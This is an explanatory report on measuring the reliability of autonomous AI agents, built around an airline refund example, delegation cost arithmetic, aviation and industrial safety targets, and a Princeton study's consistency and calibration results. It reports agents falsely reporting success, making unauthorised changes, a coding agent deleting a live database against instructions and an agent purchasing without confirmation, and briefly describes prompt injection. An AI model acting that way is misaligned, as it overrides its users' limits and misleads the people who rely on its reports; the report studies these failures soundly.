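# Robustness and reliability as conditions for trusting autonomous AI systems

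## What do reliability and robustness mean for a system that acts on its own?

The reliability of a system that acts on its own is how dependably it does what it is able to do. Robustness is one part of reliability. It is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, whether by accident or because someone tries to make the system fail. Engineers have applied both ideas to aircraft, reactors and cars for decades. The ideas now matter for language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, because developers have begun connecting these models to software that changes bookings, moves money and edits databases, often without anyone checking each step.

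An airline might use a language model to help handle refunds. When a passenger writes that her flight was cancelled, the software looks up the booking and the fare rules, and the model drafts a reply proposing a sum. A clerk reads the draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. After some months the drafts look good, so the airline removes the clerk, and the same software now reads the request, checks the rules and pays the refund. The model is no better or worse than before, but mistakes that the clerk used to fix in half a minute now cost the airline or the passenger money.

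Some airlines already use AI for tasks such as refunds and rebooking. Air India uses Agentforce, from the software company Salesforce, to run the checks, approvals and back-office steps of a refund. The Tribune's *Air India Accelerates Customer Service Transformation with Salesforce Agentforce*, which carries Salesforce's press release of September 2026, gives the internal processing time as about four hours, down from about 14 days. These figures come from the vendor and measure speed, not correctness. In the United States, Delta Air Lines has opened its Concierge assistant, whose functions include cancellations and rebooking, to every member of its loyalty programme (Falconer, 2026, *Delta rolls out AI-powered Concierge to all SkyMiles Members*).

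Software of this kind is called an agent, though the word has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two companies' definitions. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Here, "agent" means a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, files or a booking database, that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the loop in which the agent works. In this loop, the model outputs a request for an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next request.

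A fault can be in the model, in the scaffold or in the connection between them. View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026) describes a passenger who asked Concierge, Delta's assistant, to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant confirmed that the return was still booked, but the refund record listed both flights as cancelled. The blogger guesses that the request became a cancellation of the whole ticket somewhere between the model and the ticketing system. This is one passenger's account and one blogger's diagnosis, but it fairly illustrates how such a failure looks from outside the system.

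*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds responsibility, accountability, clear boundaries and some means of establishing trust. For questions of reliability, it is more useful to define delegation narrowly, as letting a system's output take effect without a person checking it first. By this definition, the airline began delegating refunds only on the day the clerk who read the drafts left.

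### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Developers usually report it as a success rate on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. Suppose the airline tries its agent on 100 old refund requests and it gets 60 right. Two very different agents could get this score. One might succeed on the same 60 requests every time and fail on the same 40. The airline can then find out what the 40 have in common and send requests like them to clerks. The other might have a 60% chance on every request, so no request is safe to hand over. The two agents are equally capable by this measure, but only the first is of much use unsupervised.

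Agents similar to the second one occur in practice. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) observes that the same model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on another. Lack of skill cannot explain the failure, since the model has already shown that it can do the task. The paper's explanation is that language models usually pick their output with some randomness at each step, so two runs can drift into different sequences of actions. It argues that these failures call for tighter constraints on how an agent proceeds, whereas failures of capability call for better models.

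A system can also be reliable without being very capable. For example, a ten-line script that refunds cancelled flights at the price paid, and passes everything else to a clerk, can do very little, but it is very reliable within that narrow range.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) give the most developed account of the distinction between capability and reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that two agents with the same success rate can still fail in quite different ways, which seems right as a point of logic. They grant that an agent that never fails is consistent by definition, but say that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks. In a companion essay, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of its failures.

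### Four parts of reliability

The Princeton group looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and found the same four concerns under different names.

- Consistency means that the agent gives the same result when it meets the same task again under the same conditions.
- Robustness means that the agent keeps working when conditions are less than ideal, or at least gets worse gradually instead of collapsing.
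- Predictability means that people can tell beforehand when the agent is likely to fail, above all from how confident it reports itself to be.
- Limited harm means that when the agent does fail, the damage is small and preferably reversible.

Nuclear regulators want a reactor's protection system to respond identically every time conditions call for a shutdown. An airline's refund agent lacks this reliability if it approves a claim on three tries out of five and denies it on the other two. Passengers in identical circumstances then get different answers, and the airline may be sued. Car makers test robustness by checking how a vehicle copes with a failed sensor or bad weather. Similar tests for the refund agent might include a database that starts returning dates in a new format, or a passenger who words an ordinary request in an unusual way.

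The Delta case belongs under predictability because the passenger had no sign that anything was wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs by eight families of models on simulated customer-service tasks, including airline tasks, and counted how often an agent reported success when the records showed that it had failed. These false reports made up 44–52% of all failures in the settings where only the agent controlled the system, and 3% in a setting where a simulated user could check the result independently. The contrast suggests that an independent check of the records is a better safeguard than a confident message from the agent, although the settings also differed in other ways.

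The fourth part is limiting the harm that failures cause. Aviation authorities aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and tolerate minor faults far more readily. An airline could likewise forbid its agent to pay more than $500 without a supervisor's approval. The Princeton group calls this part "safety", in a deliberately narrow sense. "Limited harm" is plainer and avoids a confusion that Rabanser and colleagues warn about, since an agent can be consistent, robust and well aware of its error rate while pursuing something its user never intended. Some of the four parts are also undesirable in certain systems. For example, a brainstorming tool is useless if it is so consistent that it produces identical ideas each time.

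Reliability engineers use an older and stricter definition of reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period, under stated operating conditions. The Princeton group argues that nobody can yet calculate this probability properly for AI agents, because every input to the calculation is missing. People disagree about what counts as a failure, such as whether the refund agent has failed if it pays the right sum but skips the identity check. No one can list in advance the requests it will receive, and its operating conditions shift as software, fare rules and customers change. The four parts can be measured in the meantime, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee that an aircraft certificate implies.

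### The average and the worst case

Average-case performance is how well a system does across all the cases in a test. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the most unfavourable version of each case, or on the most damaging case. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a score for each. Testers run every task under several variations, such as noisy instructions or unreliable tools. The average score is the share of all runs that succeed, and the worst-case score counts only the tasks that the system completes under every variation.

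An agent can have a high average success rate and a worst-case score of zero. The worst-case score is the share of requests that the agent handles correctly in every wording. If ten refund requests are each worded in five ways, an agent that fails on exactly one wording of each request succeeds on 40 of 50 runs, an average of 80%, but its worst-case score is zero. An agent that fails on all five wordings of two requests and on nothing else also averages 80%, and its worst-case score is 80%.

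A high average success rate also doesn't rule out consistent failure on some kinds of request, because rare cases have little effect on the average. If one request in a thousand involves a ticket split between two airlines, and the agent gets every one of these wrong, its success rate falls by only a tenth of a percentage point, which no one reading the test results would notice. At an airline that handles half a million requests a year, the agent would make this mistake 500 times a year.

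Averages also count every failure equally, however much harm it does. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contrasts a harmless timeout with a catastrophic data leak, which a plain success rate scores the same. Some damage also happens in runs recorded as successes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 models on 201 office-style tasks and checked whether the agents also made changes they had no authority to make. The agents reached the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, made an unauthorised change in 15.2%, and did both in 11.4%. Ambiguous instructions explain much of this. On the 156 tasks without ambiguity, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change, which is much lower but still high for software with access to a payment system.

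The Princeton group keeps its harm measure out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get an excellent average score.

### Accident and attack

Conditions can turn unfavourable by accident, as when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. This is called distribution shift, and for an agent it covers more than unfamiliar requests. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists outside tools whose interfaces change, stored memories that go out of date, and tasks that involve more text than the model handled in training. It adds that an agent's own actions can change its surroundings. For example, if passengers hear that the refund agent is lenient about missed connections, next month's requests will differ from last month's.

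People can also create unfavourable conditions on purpose. An adversarial input is one chosen to make a system fail, such as an email containing text that the agent mistakes for an instruction (security researchers call this prompt injection).

A weakness that is harmless in ordinary use can be serious under attack. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real passenger, so the change harms nobody. But anyone who guesses a booking reference could use the same shortcut. In ordinary traffic the flaw might cause trouble once in many thousands of calls, and a test on that traffic would estimate the rate quite well. An attacker who has found the flaw will use it on every call. Even a high success rate on ordinary cases is therefore poor evidence about attacks, because the attacker chooses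 the cases.

Writers disagree on whether "robustness" refers to handling natural variation and faults, resisting attacks, or both. The Princeton study measures natural variation and incidental faults, and did not evaluate attacks. In security research, the word tends to refer to attacks. According to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026), researchers commonly define adversarial robustness by small changes to the inputs of a static model. The article extends the idea to agents whose decisions affect what they encounter next. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) uses both senses and argues that an agent in an open environment needs both kinds of robustness, because natural shifts cause silent failures and attacks cause targeted ones.

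The difference matters in practice because a supplier could truthfully call an agent robust for coping with reordered database fields, even though the same agent might pay out to anyone who writes the right sentence in an email. From here on, this report uses "robustness" for both accidental change and attack, specifying the kind of change where it matters, and "reliability" for all four parts.

### Review or final action

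How reliable an airline's system needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. In augmentation someone does, as the clerk did, while in automation the output is the final action. According to Rabanser and colleagues, coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers could review suggestions before they went into the finished program. They call this a reliability "discount".

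Human review makes a less reliable agent acceptable only to the extent that the reviewer can catch its errors. A clerk who approves 300 drafts an hour is not checking them, and one who sees the agent's summary but not the booking record would have approved the Delta confirmation.

Many real systems fall between the two. Air India's email system generates replies, for eligible cases, only when its confidence exceeds 95%, with human oversight where required, according to Business Standard's *Air India expands Salesforce's AI use to streamline customer services*. Whether this threshold protects anyone depends on predictability, meaning here how closely the system's confidence matches its accuracy. If replies rated at 95% are right 95% of the time, the airline knows what risk it has accepted, but if they are right only 60% of the time, the threshold lets through the errors it was meant to stop.

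A system that only answers questions, without the power to move money, can also be a form of automation. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although the airline's policy ruled this out, and he bought a full-fare ticket because of that answer. No employee had read the answer before he relied on it, so for practical purposes it was the final action. The Princeton group recounts that the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

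The Princeton group judges that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. At the refund desk, such an agent would get 100 of every thousand cases wrong. A clerk could catch these errors if the agent only drafted decisions, but they would reach passengers if it acted on its own.

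## How reliable must a system be before it can work unsupervised?

The success rate an agent needs before it can work unsupervised depends on the job, and a short calculation gives it. For example, whether 100 wrong refunds in every thousand are too many for an airline depends on what a wrong refund costs, what a clerk's check costs, and whether the airline can get its money back.

### A rule for delegation

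Let B be the airline's benefit from a correctly handled request, L its loss from a failure that nobody notices, and V the cost of having a clerk check the agent's work. The agent succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails. The airline can leave the request undone, let the agent act alone, or let it act only after a clerk's check.

| Choice | Average value per request |
|---|---|
| Leave the request undone | 0 |
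| Agent acts alone | pB − (1 − p)L |
| Agent acts after a check | pB − V |

The value of checked work assumes that the clerk catches every failure, and that the airline gains nothing and loses nothing from a caught failure because it doesn't act on it.

Letting the agent act alone is better than doing nothing when pB > (1 − p)L, which means p > L/(B + L). It is better than having the clerk check its work when (1 − p)L < V, which means p > 1 − V/L. The airline should therefore remove the clerk only if the agent's mistakes would cost less, on average, than the clerk does.

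Suppose a correct refund is worth $20 to the airline, a clerk's check costs $5 and an unnoticed failure costs $1,000. An agent acting alone is better than nothing if it succeeds more than about 98% of the time, but removing the clerk saves money only if the agent succeeds more than 99.5% of the time, which means fewer than one failure in 200 requests. An agent at 99% would earn the airline $9.80 per request alone and $14.80 with the clerk. The 90% agent would lose $82 per request alone but earn $13 with the clerk, so it can be a useful assistant even though it is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

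If an unnoticed failure costs $1 million instead, the success rate needed to remove the clerk rises to 99.9995%, or one failure in 200,000. If the agent only sorts requests into folders and a misfiled one costs $4 to fix, a $5 check is never worth paying for, and the agent needs to be right only about 17% of the time to be worth using.

The cheaper it is to check an agent's work, the more reliable the agent must be before it should work unsupervised. If better software cuts the cost of a check from $5 to $1, the success rate at which the airline should remove the clerk rises from 99.5% to 99.9%. If a check costs more than the $20 that a correct refund is worth, checked work always loses money, and the agent only has to beat the 98.0% at which unsupervised work breaks even.

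### Mistakes that someone can undo, and checks that miss some

A failure costs less if someone can later find and reverse it. Suppose the airline's monthly audit finds nine in ten wrong refunds and recovers the money at a cost of $20 each, while the tenth still costs $1,000. The average loss per failure is then $118, and the success rate needed to remove the clerk falls from 99.5% to about 95.8%. This works only if the auditors check the payment records rather than the agent's own reports, since agents often report success when they have failed.

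The assumption that checking catches every failure is generous. If a hurried clerk catches only half of them, the check prevents only half as much loss, and the rate at which removing the clerk pays falls to 99.0%. But the agent hasn't become any safer. Checked work now loses money too, unless the agent succeeds more than about 97% of the time. The 90% agent, which earned $13 per request under a perfect check, loses $37 under this one. (Whether the clerk merely blocks a failure or also corrects it hardly matters here. Correcting it for free would move the 99.5% figure by about a hundredth of a percentage point.)

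The calculation also assumes that p is known and is the same for every request. An airline would do better to apply the rule separately to each kind of request, since an agent may be good enough at simple cancellations but very poor at handling tickets split between two airlines. Establishing that p is 99.9995% is also hard.

### Why severity needs its own count

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose software builds programs from written requests, deleted a database in live use despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues mention this incident and another in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A success rate doesn't measure how much harm such failures do.

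Suppose two refund agents both succeed on 99% of requests. One makes only small mistakes, costing $10 each, so its average loss is 10 cents per request and the airline has no reason to pay for a $5 check. The other makes mostly the same small mistakes, but on one request in 10,000 it destroys records worth $1 million. Its average loss is about $100 per request, five times what a correct refund is worth, so the airline shouldn't let it act alone. A trial of 200 requests would probably not reveal the difference, because the dangerous agent has about a 98% chance of completing it without destroying anything.

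The Princeton group's harm measure separates how often an agent breaks a rule from how bad the consequences are. It weights each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and averages these weights over only the tasks in which a violation occurred. The safety score is 1 minus the product of this average and the share of tasks with a violation. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a severe violation in 1%. The weights also treat a severe violation as only four times as bad as a minor one, although deleting a company's database can easily cost thousands of times as much as a trivial slip. Anyone deciding what to delegate should therefore look at frequency and severity separately, preferably with severity in money or another natural unit.

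The Replit incident also suggests applying the rule to each action rather than to the agent as a whole. A failed attempt to read a database does little harm, so an agent can do this unsupervised even with a modest success rate. Mistakenly deleting a database might cost $1 million, so a $5 check is worthwhile unless the agent makes that mistake less than once in 200,000 attempts. If one action in a hundred is dangerous, checking only those costs an average of five cents per action.

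Replit's agent was instructed not to delete the database, but it evidently had the access it needed to do so. An instruction can make a harmful action less likely, but withholding access prevents it, and a separate backup reduces the loss if data is deleted.

### Targets in aviation and industrial safety

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks aircraft manufacturers to identify each "failure condition", such as the loss of a function, and classify it by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance, not law, gives the acceptable range of probabilities for each class. A minor condition, which might cause physical discomfort, can have an average probability of about one in a thousand per flight hour. The limit falls to one in 100,000 for a major condition and one in 10 million for a hazardous one, which could kill or seriously injure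 a few people. The limit for a catastrophic condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill many people, is one in a billion.

This last figure applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, although people often shorten it to "one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours", which sounds like a target for the whole aircraft. The FAA traces the figure to the British authorities who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all such faults together. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

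The figure therefore depends partly on rough assumptions, and the FAA doesn't treat it as enough by itself. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can lead to a catastrophe. It warns in its guidance that the probabilities are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

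Industrial safety uses different units. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is a general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous machinery and processes, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, gives the limits for each. For a safety function that has to act less than once a year on average, level 4 means a probability of failure between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 each time it has to act. For one that acts more often or continuously, level 4 means one dangerous failure per 100 million to one billion hours.

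No one may claim that a single system fails less often than the lower ends of these ranges. The standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), explains that these limits represent what engineers can achieve for relatively complex systems. Rabanser and colleagues mistake the lower limit for the requirement when they give the level 4 requirement as a failure probability below one in 100,000. Some industries exclude level 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

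| Setting | Failure rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent without a clerk, $1,000 loss | below 1 in 200 | per request |
| Refund agent without a clerk, $1 million loss | below 1 in 200,000 | per request |
| Catastrophic failure condition (FAA) | about 1 in 1 billion or less | per flight hour, for each condition |
| Level 4, called on less than once a year (Lundteigen) | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | per demand |
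| Level 4, frequent or continuous use (Lundteigen) | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | per hour |

Software that handles many requests an hour has a much higher failure rate per hour than per request. At one failure in 200,000 requests, an airline that handles half a million requests a year would have two or three of these $1 million mistakes annually. If the requests arrive evenly around the clock, that is about three failures per 10,000 hours, which the FAA's guidance would accept only for a minor condition. The airline might still benefit financially, because it would save $2.5 million a year on clerks. That tradeoff would be harder to defend if the failures injured people who had no share in the savings.

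### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work" (transcript on Patel's website; interview covered by Fortune, 2025).

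If he is right, a refund agent that starts at 90% needs about 1.3 more nines to reach 99.5%, and about 4.3 more to reach 99.9995%. The second goal would take only a little over three times as much work as the first, even though it requires a thousand times fewer failures. But each nine saves less money than the one before. Over a thousand requests, with a $1,000 loss per failure, going from 90% to 99% saves $90,000, reaching 99.9% saves another $9,000, and the next nine saves $900. At some point it is cheaper to keep the clerk or to reduce the loss per failure. Capping what the agent can pay out, so that its worst mistake costs $1,000 instead of $1 million, lowers the requirement by three nines without improving the agent.

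Karpathy's claim is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement. He said that his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years and that he didn't know which, and he didn't specify whether he was counting failures per mile, per drive or per decision. His best evidence is a faultless ride he recalled taking in a Waymo car around 2014. He pointed out that more than a decade later the company still had few cars on the road, with people in remote centres helping to run them. This is good evidence that an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product, but much weaker evidence that the fourth nine takes as much work as the second.

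Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, may take more work than the last, because developers have to find failures before they can fix them. At 99% they can expect ten failures in 1,000 runs, but at 99.99% they would need 100,000 runs to find as many. A company with a large fleet of cars or millions of users can easily collect that many runs, but a small airline testing a refund agent can't. But progress could also come in jumps, since one change sometimes removes a whole class of failures.

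It is also unclear how far the experience of self-driving applies to language models. Patel objected that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and unfamiliar situations, which newer models can partly handle already. Moving an agent to a new job might then be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced. He said language models still have many gaps, and he thought serious software work has similarly high stakes because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. The Princeton group found that recent gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability, which fits his view, though their scores don't measure reliability in nines. Patel also argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed, and added that software is vastly easier to change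 than anything physical. If so, developers of agents may add each nine faster than Tesla did, even if they need just as many.

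## How consistent are current agents on repeated tasks?

An airline that wants to apply the delegation rule needs to know how often its agent succeeds and whether it succeeds on the same requests every time. Rabanser and colleagues measured both for 15 language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). Agents built on the newer models succeed far more often, but they still solve some tasks on one attempt and fail them on the next.

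### How the study worked

The study used two benchmarks. One of them, GAIA, has 165 questions that take several steps to answer, often with a web browser, attached files or a short program. People typically get more than 90% right. The agent's answer has to match the reference answer exactly, apart from small formatting differences.

τ-bench (tau-bench) simulates a customer-service desk. A simulated customer asks for something, such as a changed booking, and the agent talks to the customer and edits a database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the expected state. The study used only the airline tasks, and only 26 of the original 50, because an earlier audit had found errors such as wrong answer keys in the other 24.

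Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers turned off random sampling of outputs where a model allowed it. Reasoning models, which produce long intermediate working before they answer, don't allow this, so they ran on their default settings. Even without random sampling, runs can still differ because servers do the arithmetic slightly differently each time.

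The researchers then changed the conditions in three tests. In the first, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that people use in real messages. In the second, each tool call had a 20% chance of hitting a fault, usually a timeout or a server error. In the third, the tools returned data in altered formats, for example with renamed fields or a 12-hour clock instead of a 24-hour one.

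After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it had succeeded. They also used GPT-4o to check the run records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

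Of the two refund agents that each got 60 of 100 requests right, the one that always handles the same 60 correctly scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 for every request. The one with a 60% chance on every request scores (1.2 − 1)², which is 0.04.

Researchers also compare such agents with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For the first agent, both average 60% across its requests, regardless of the number of attempts. For the second, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, while pass^5 is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes her tests would care about the 99%, while an airline would care more about the 8%, the chance that five passengers with identical claims all get the right answer.

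Five attempts give only a rough estimate of p, which makes agents look more consistent than they are. The second agent would sometimes succeed in all five by luck, and its measured score would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

The study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, has the scores for all 15 models. Seven of them are below.

| Model | Released | GAIA accuracy | GAIA consistency | τ-bench accuracy | τ-bench consistency |
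|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 12.9% | 0.84 | 20.5% | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 71.8% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 59.0% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33.2% | 0.58 | 60.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 82.1% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 79.5% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 80.8% | 0.86 |

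GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many GAIA tasks as GPT-5.2 but was hardly more consistent. Consistency did improve in Google's models, from 0.73 for both versions of Gemini 2.5 to 0.83 and 0.84 for their successors.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5% and a consistency of 0.829 on 26 tasks. The paper describes five attempts per task, but these figures fit three, because 62 successes out of 78 is 79.5% and no whole number of successes out of 130 rounds to that. If there were three, GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks. It solved 18 or 19 tasks on every attempt (a pass^3 of about 70%) and 23 or 24 at least once (a pass@3 of about 90%). An airline that looked only at pass@3 would badly overestimate what it could safely hand over to the agent.

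By the same arithmetic, the consistency score in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* means that GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks. The improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 is therefore a difference of one task, which could easily be chance.

A weak agent can also score well on consistency by failing every time. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows a consistency of 0.76 for a model that succeeded on only a fifth of its attempts. This complicates the study's finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. That is plausible, but smaller models also fail more often, and repeated failure counts as consistency. The settings may matter too, since the reasoning models sampled their outputs randomly while many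 of the older models did not.

The study also found that agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their use of time and computing also varied, especially on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a combined score for the consistency of outcomes, actions and resources of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. The researchers think consistency is easier on τ-bench because agents there have a short list of permitted tools, whereas an agent answering a GAIA question can go almost anywhere on the web.

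### Calibration and discrimination

Inconsistency would do less damage if agents could identify their failed attempts. This requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and it discriminates well if it is more confident on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails.

If an agent gets seven of ten refund requests right and reports 70% confidence on all ten, its calibration is perfect. But an airline that wants to send the doubtful cases to a clerk can't pick them out, because all ten have the same confidence score.

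Suppose the agent's confidence is 99% on each of the seven successes and 90% on each of the three failures. Its average confidence is about 96%, far above its 70% success rate, so it is badly calibrated. But its discrimination is perfect, so the airline could pay the claims rated above 95% and send the rest to a clerk. The airline would only have to set the threshold using past cases.

The study scores calibration by grouping runs with similar stated confidence, averaging the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups, and subtracting the result from 1. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5.

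| Model | GAIA calibration | GAIA discrimination | τ-bench calibration | τ-bench discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.52 |

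Calibration has clearly improved since 2024, but discrimination has not. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that between Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence matches its overall success rate more closely, but it gives users little help in identifying which tasks the model failed.

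Rabanser and colleagues report that discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench. The table shows this for OpenAI's models but not for Google's, and the scores are based on very few failures. If GPT-5.5 made 78 attempts, it failed only 16 times.

Anthropic's recent models are among the best calibrated. The top calibration score in the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page is 0.97, which appears from the paper's descriptions to be Claude Opus 4.5's. Its successor, Opus 4.7, seems to have scored only 0.76, and the paper describes it as the only model that was consistently underconfident. An airline would probably prefer this to overconfidence, because an underconfident agent would send too many cases to clerks instead of too few.

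The study summarizes predictability with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score rises with better calibration and discrimination, but it also tends to rise with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 79.5% of the time and reports 79.5% confidence on every task would score about 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.80 on GAIA, below the roughly 0.83 it would have scored by reporting its average success rate every time. A high predictability score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can flag its own mistakes.

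The study also collected the agent's confidence rating only after the agent had finished. That works for a GAIA answer, which the software can withhold if confidence is low. But by the time a τ-bench agent rates itself, it has already changed the booking or paid the refund. An airline would need the warning before the agent edits the database, and the study doesn't measure how good such a warning would be.

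### Rewording, faults and broken rules

For each change in conditions, the study divides the agent's accuracy under the change by its ordinary accuracy, and caps the result at 1. Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy the most. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy on GAIA, falling from about 47% to 32%. Newer models did better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro kept only 86% on GAIA and 84% on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 kept 91% on GAIA and all of its accuracy on τ-bench, where GPT-5.2 had kept 87%.

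Rewording generally did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench. According to the researchers, this is because a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a completely different web search, and the agent then builds on the wrong results. A similar misreading on τ-bench still leaves only a few possible actions.

The rewordings may have caused some of the loss. GPT-4o was instructed to preserve all the information, but the only filtering the paper describes removed stray formatting and very short versions. In one published example, the original is a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The reworded version names both France and Paris, which gives away part of the solution. That change makes the task easier, but other rewordings may have made tasks harder.

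Agents coped much better with tool faults and altered interfaces. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, but GPT-5.2 kept only 62%. All 15 kept at least 91% when data formats changed. On τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost about a fifth of its accuracy under faults.

The fault test was milder than a failure probability of 0.2 suggests. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. Only about one fault in ten would remain after all three retries, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls. High scores on this test show that agents can handle an occasional error, but a real outage would be harder to handle. Rabanser and colleagues say the changes they tested cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

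Newer agents also break fewer rules. GPT-4o flagged a violation in about 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's τ-bench runs and about 6% of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

At least one of GPT-5.5's remaining violations was severe, since they averaged 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but a single severe mistake can cost the airline so much that the fall in frequency matters less than it first appears.

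### How small are the gains?

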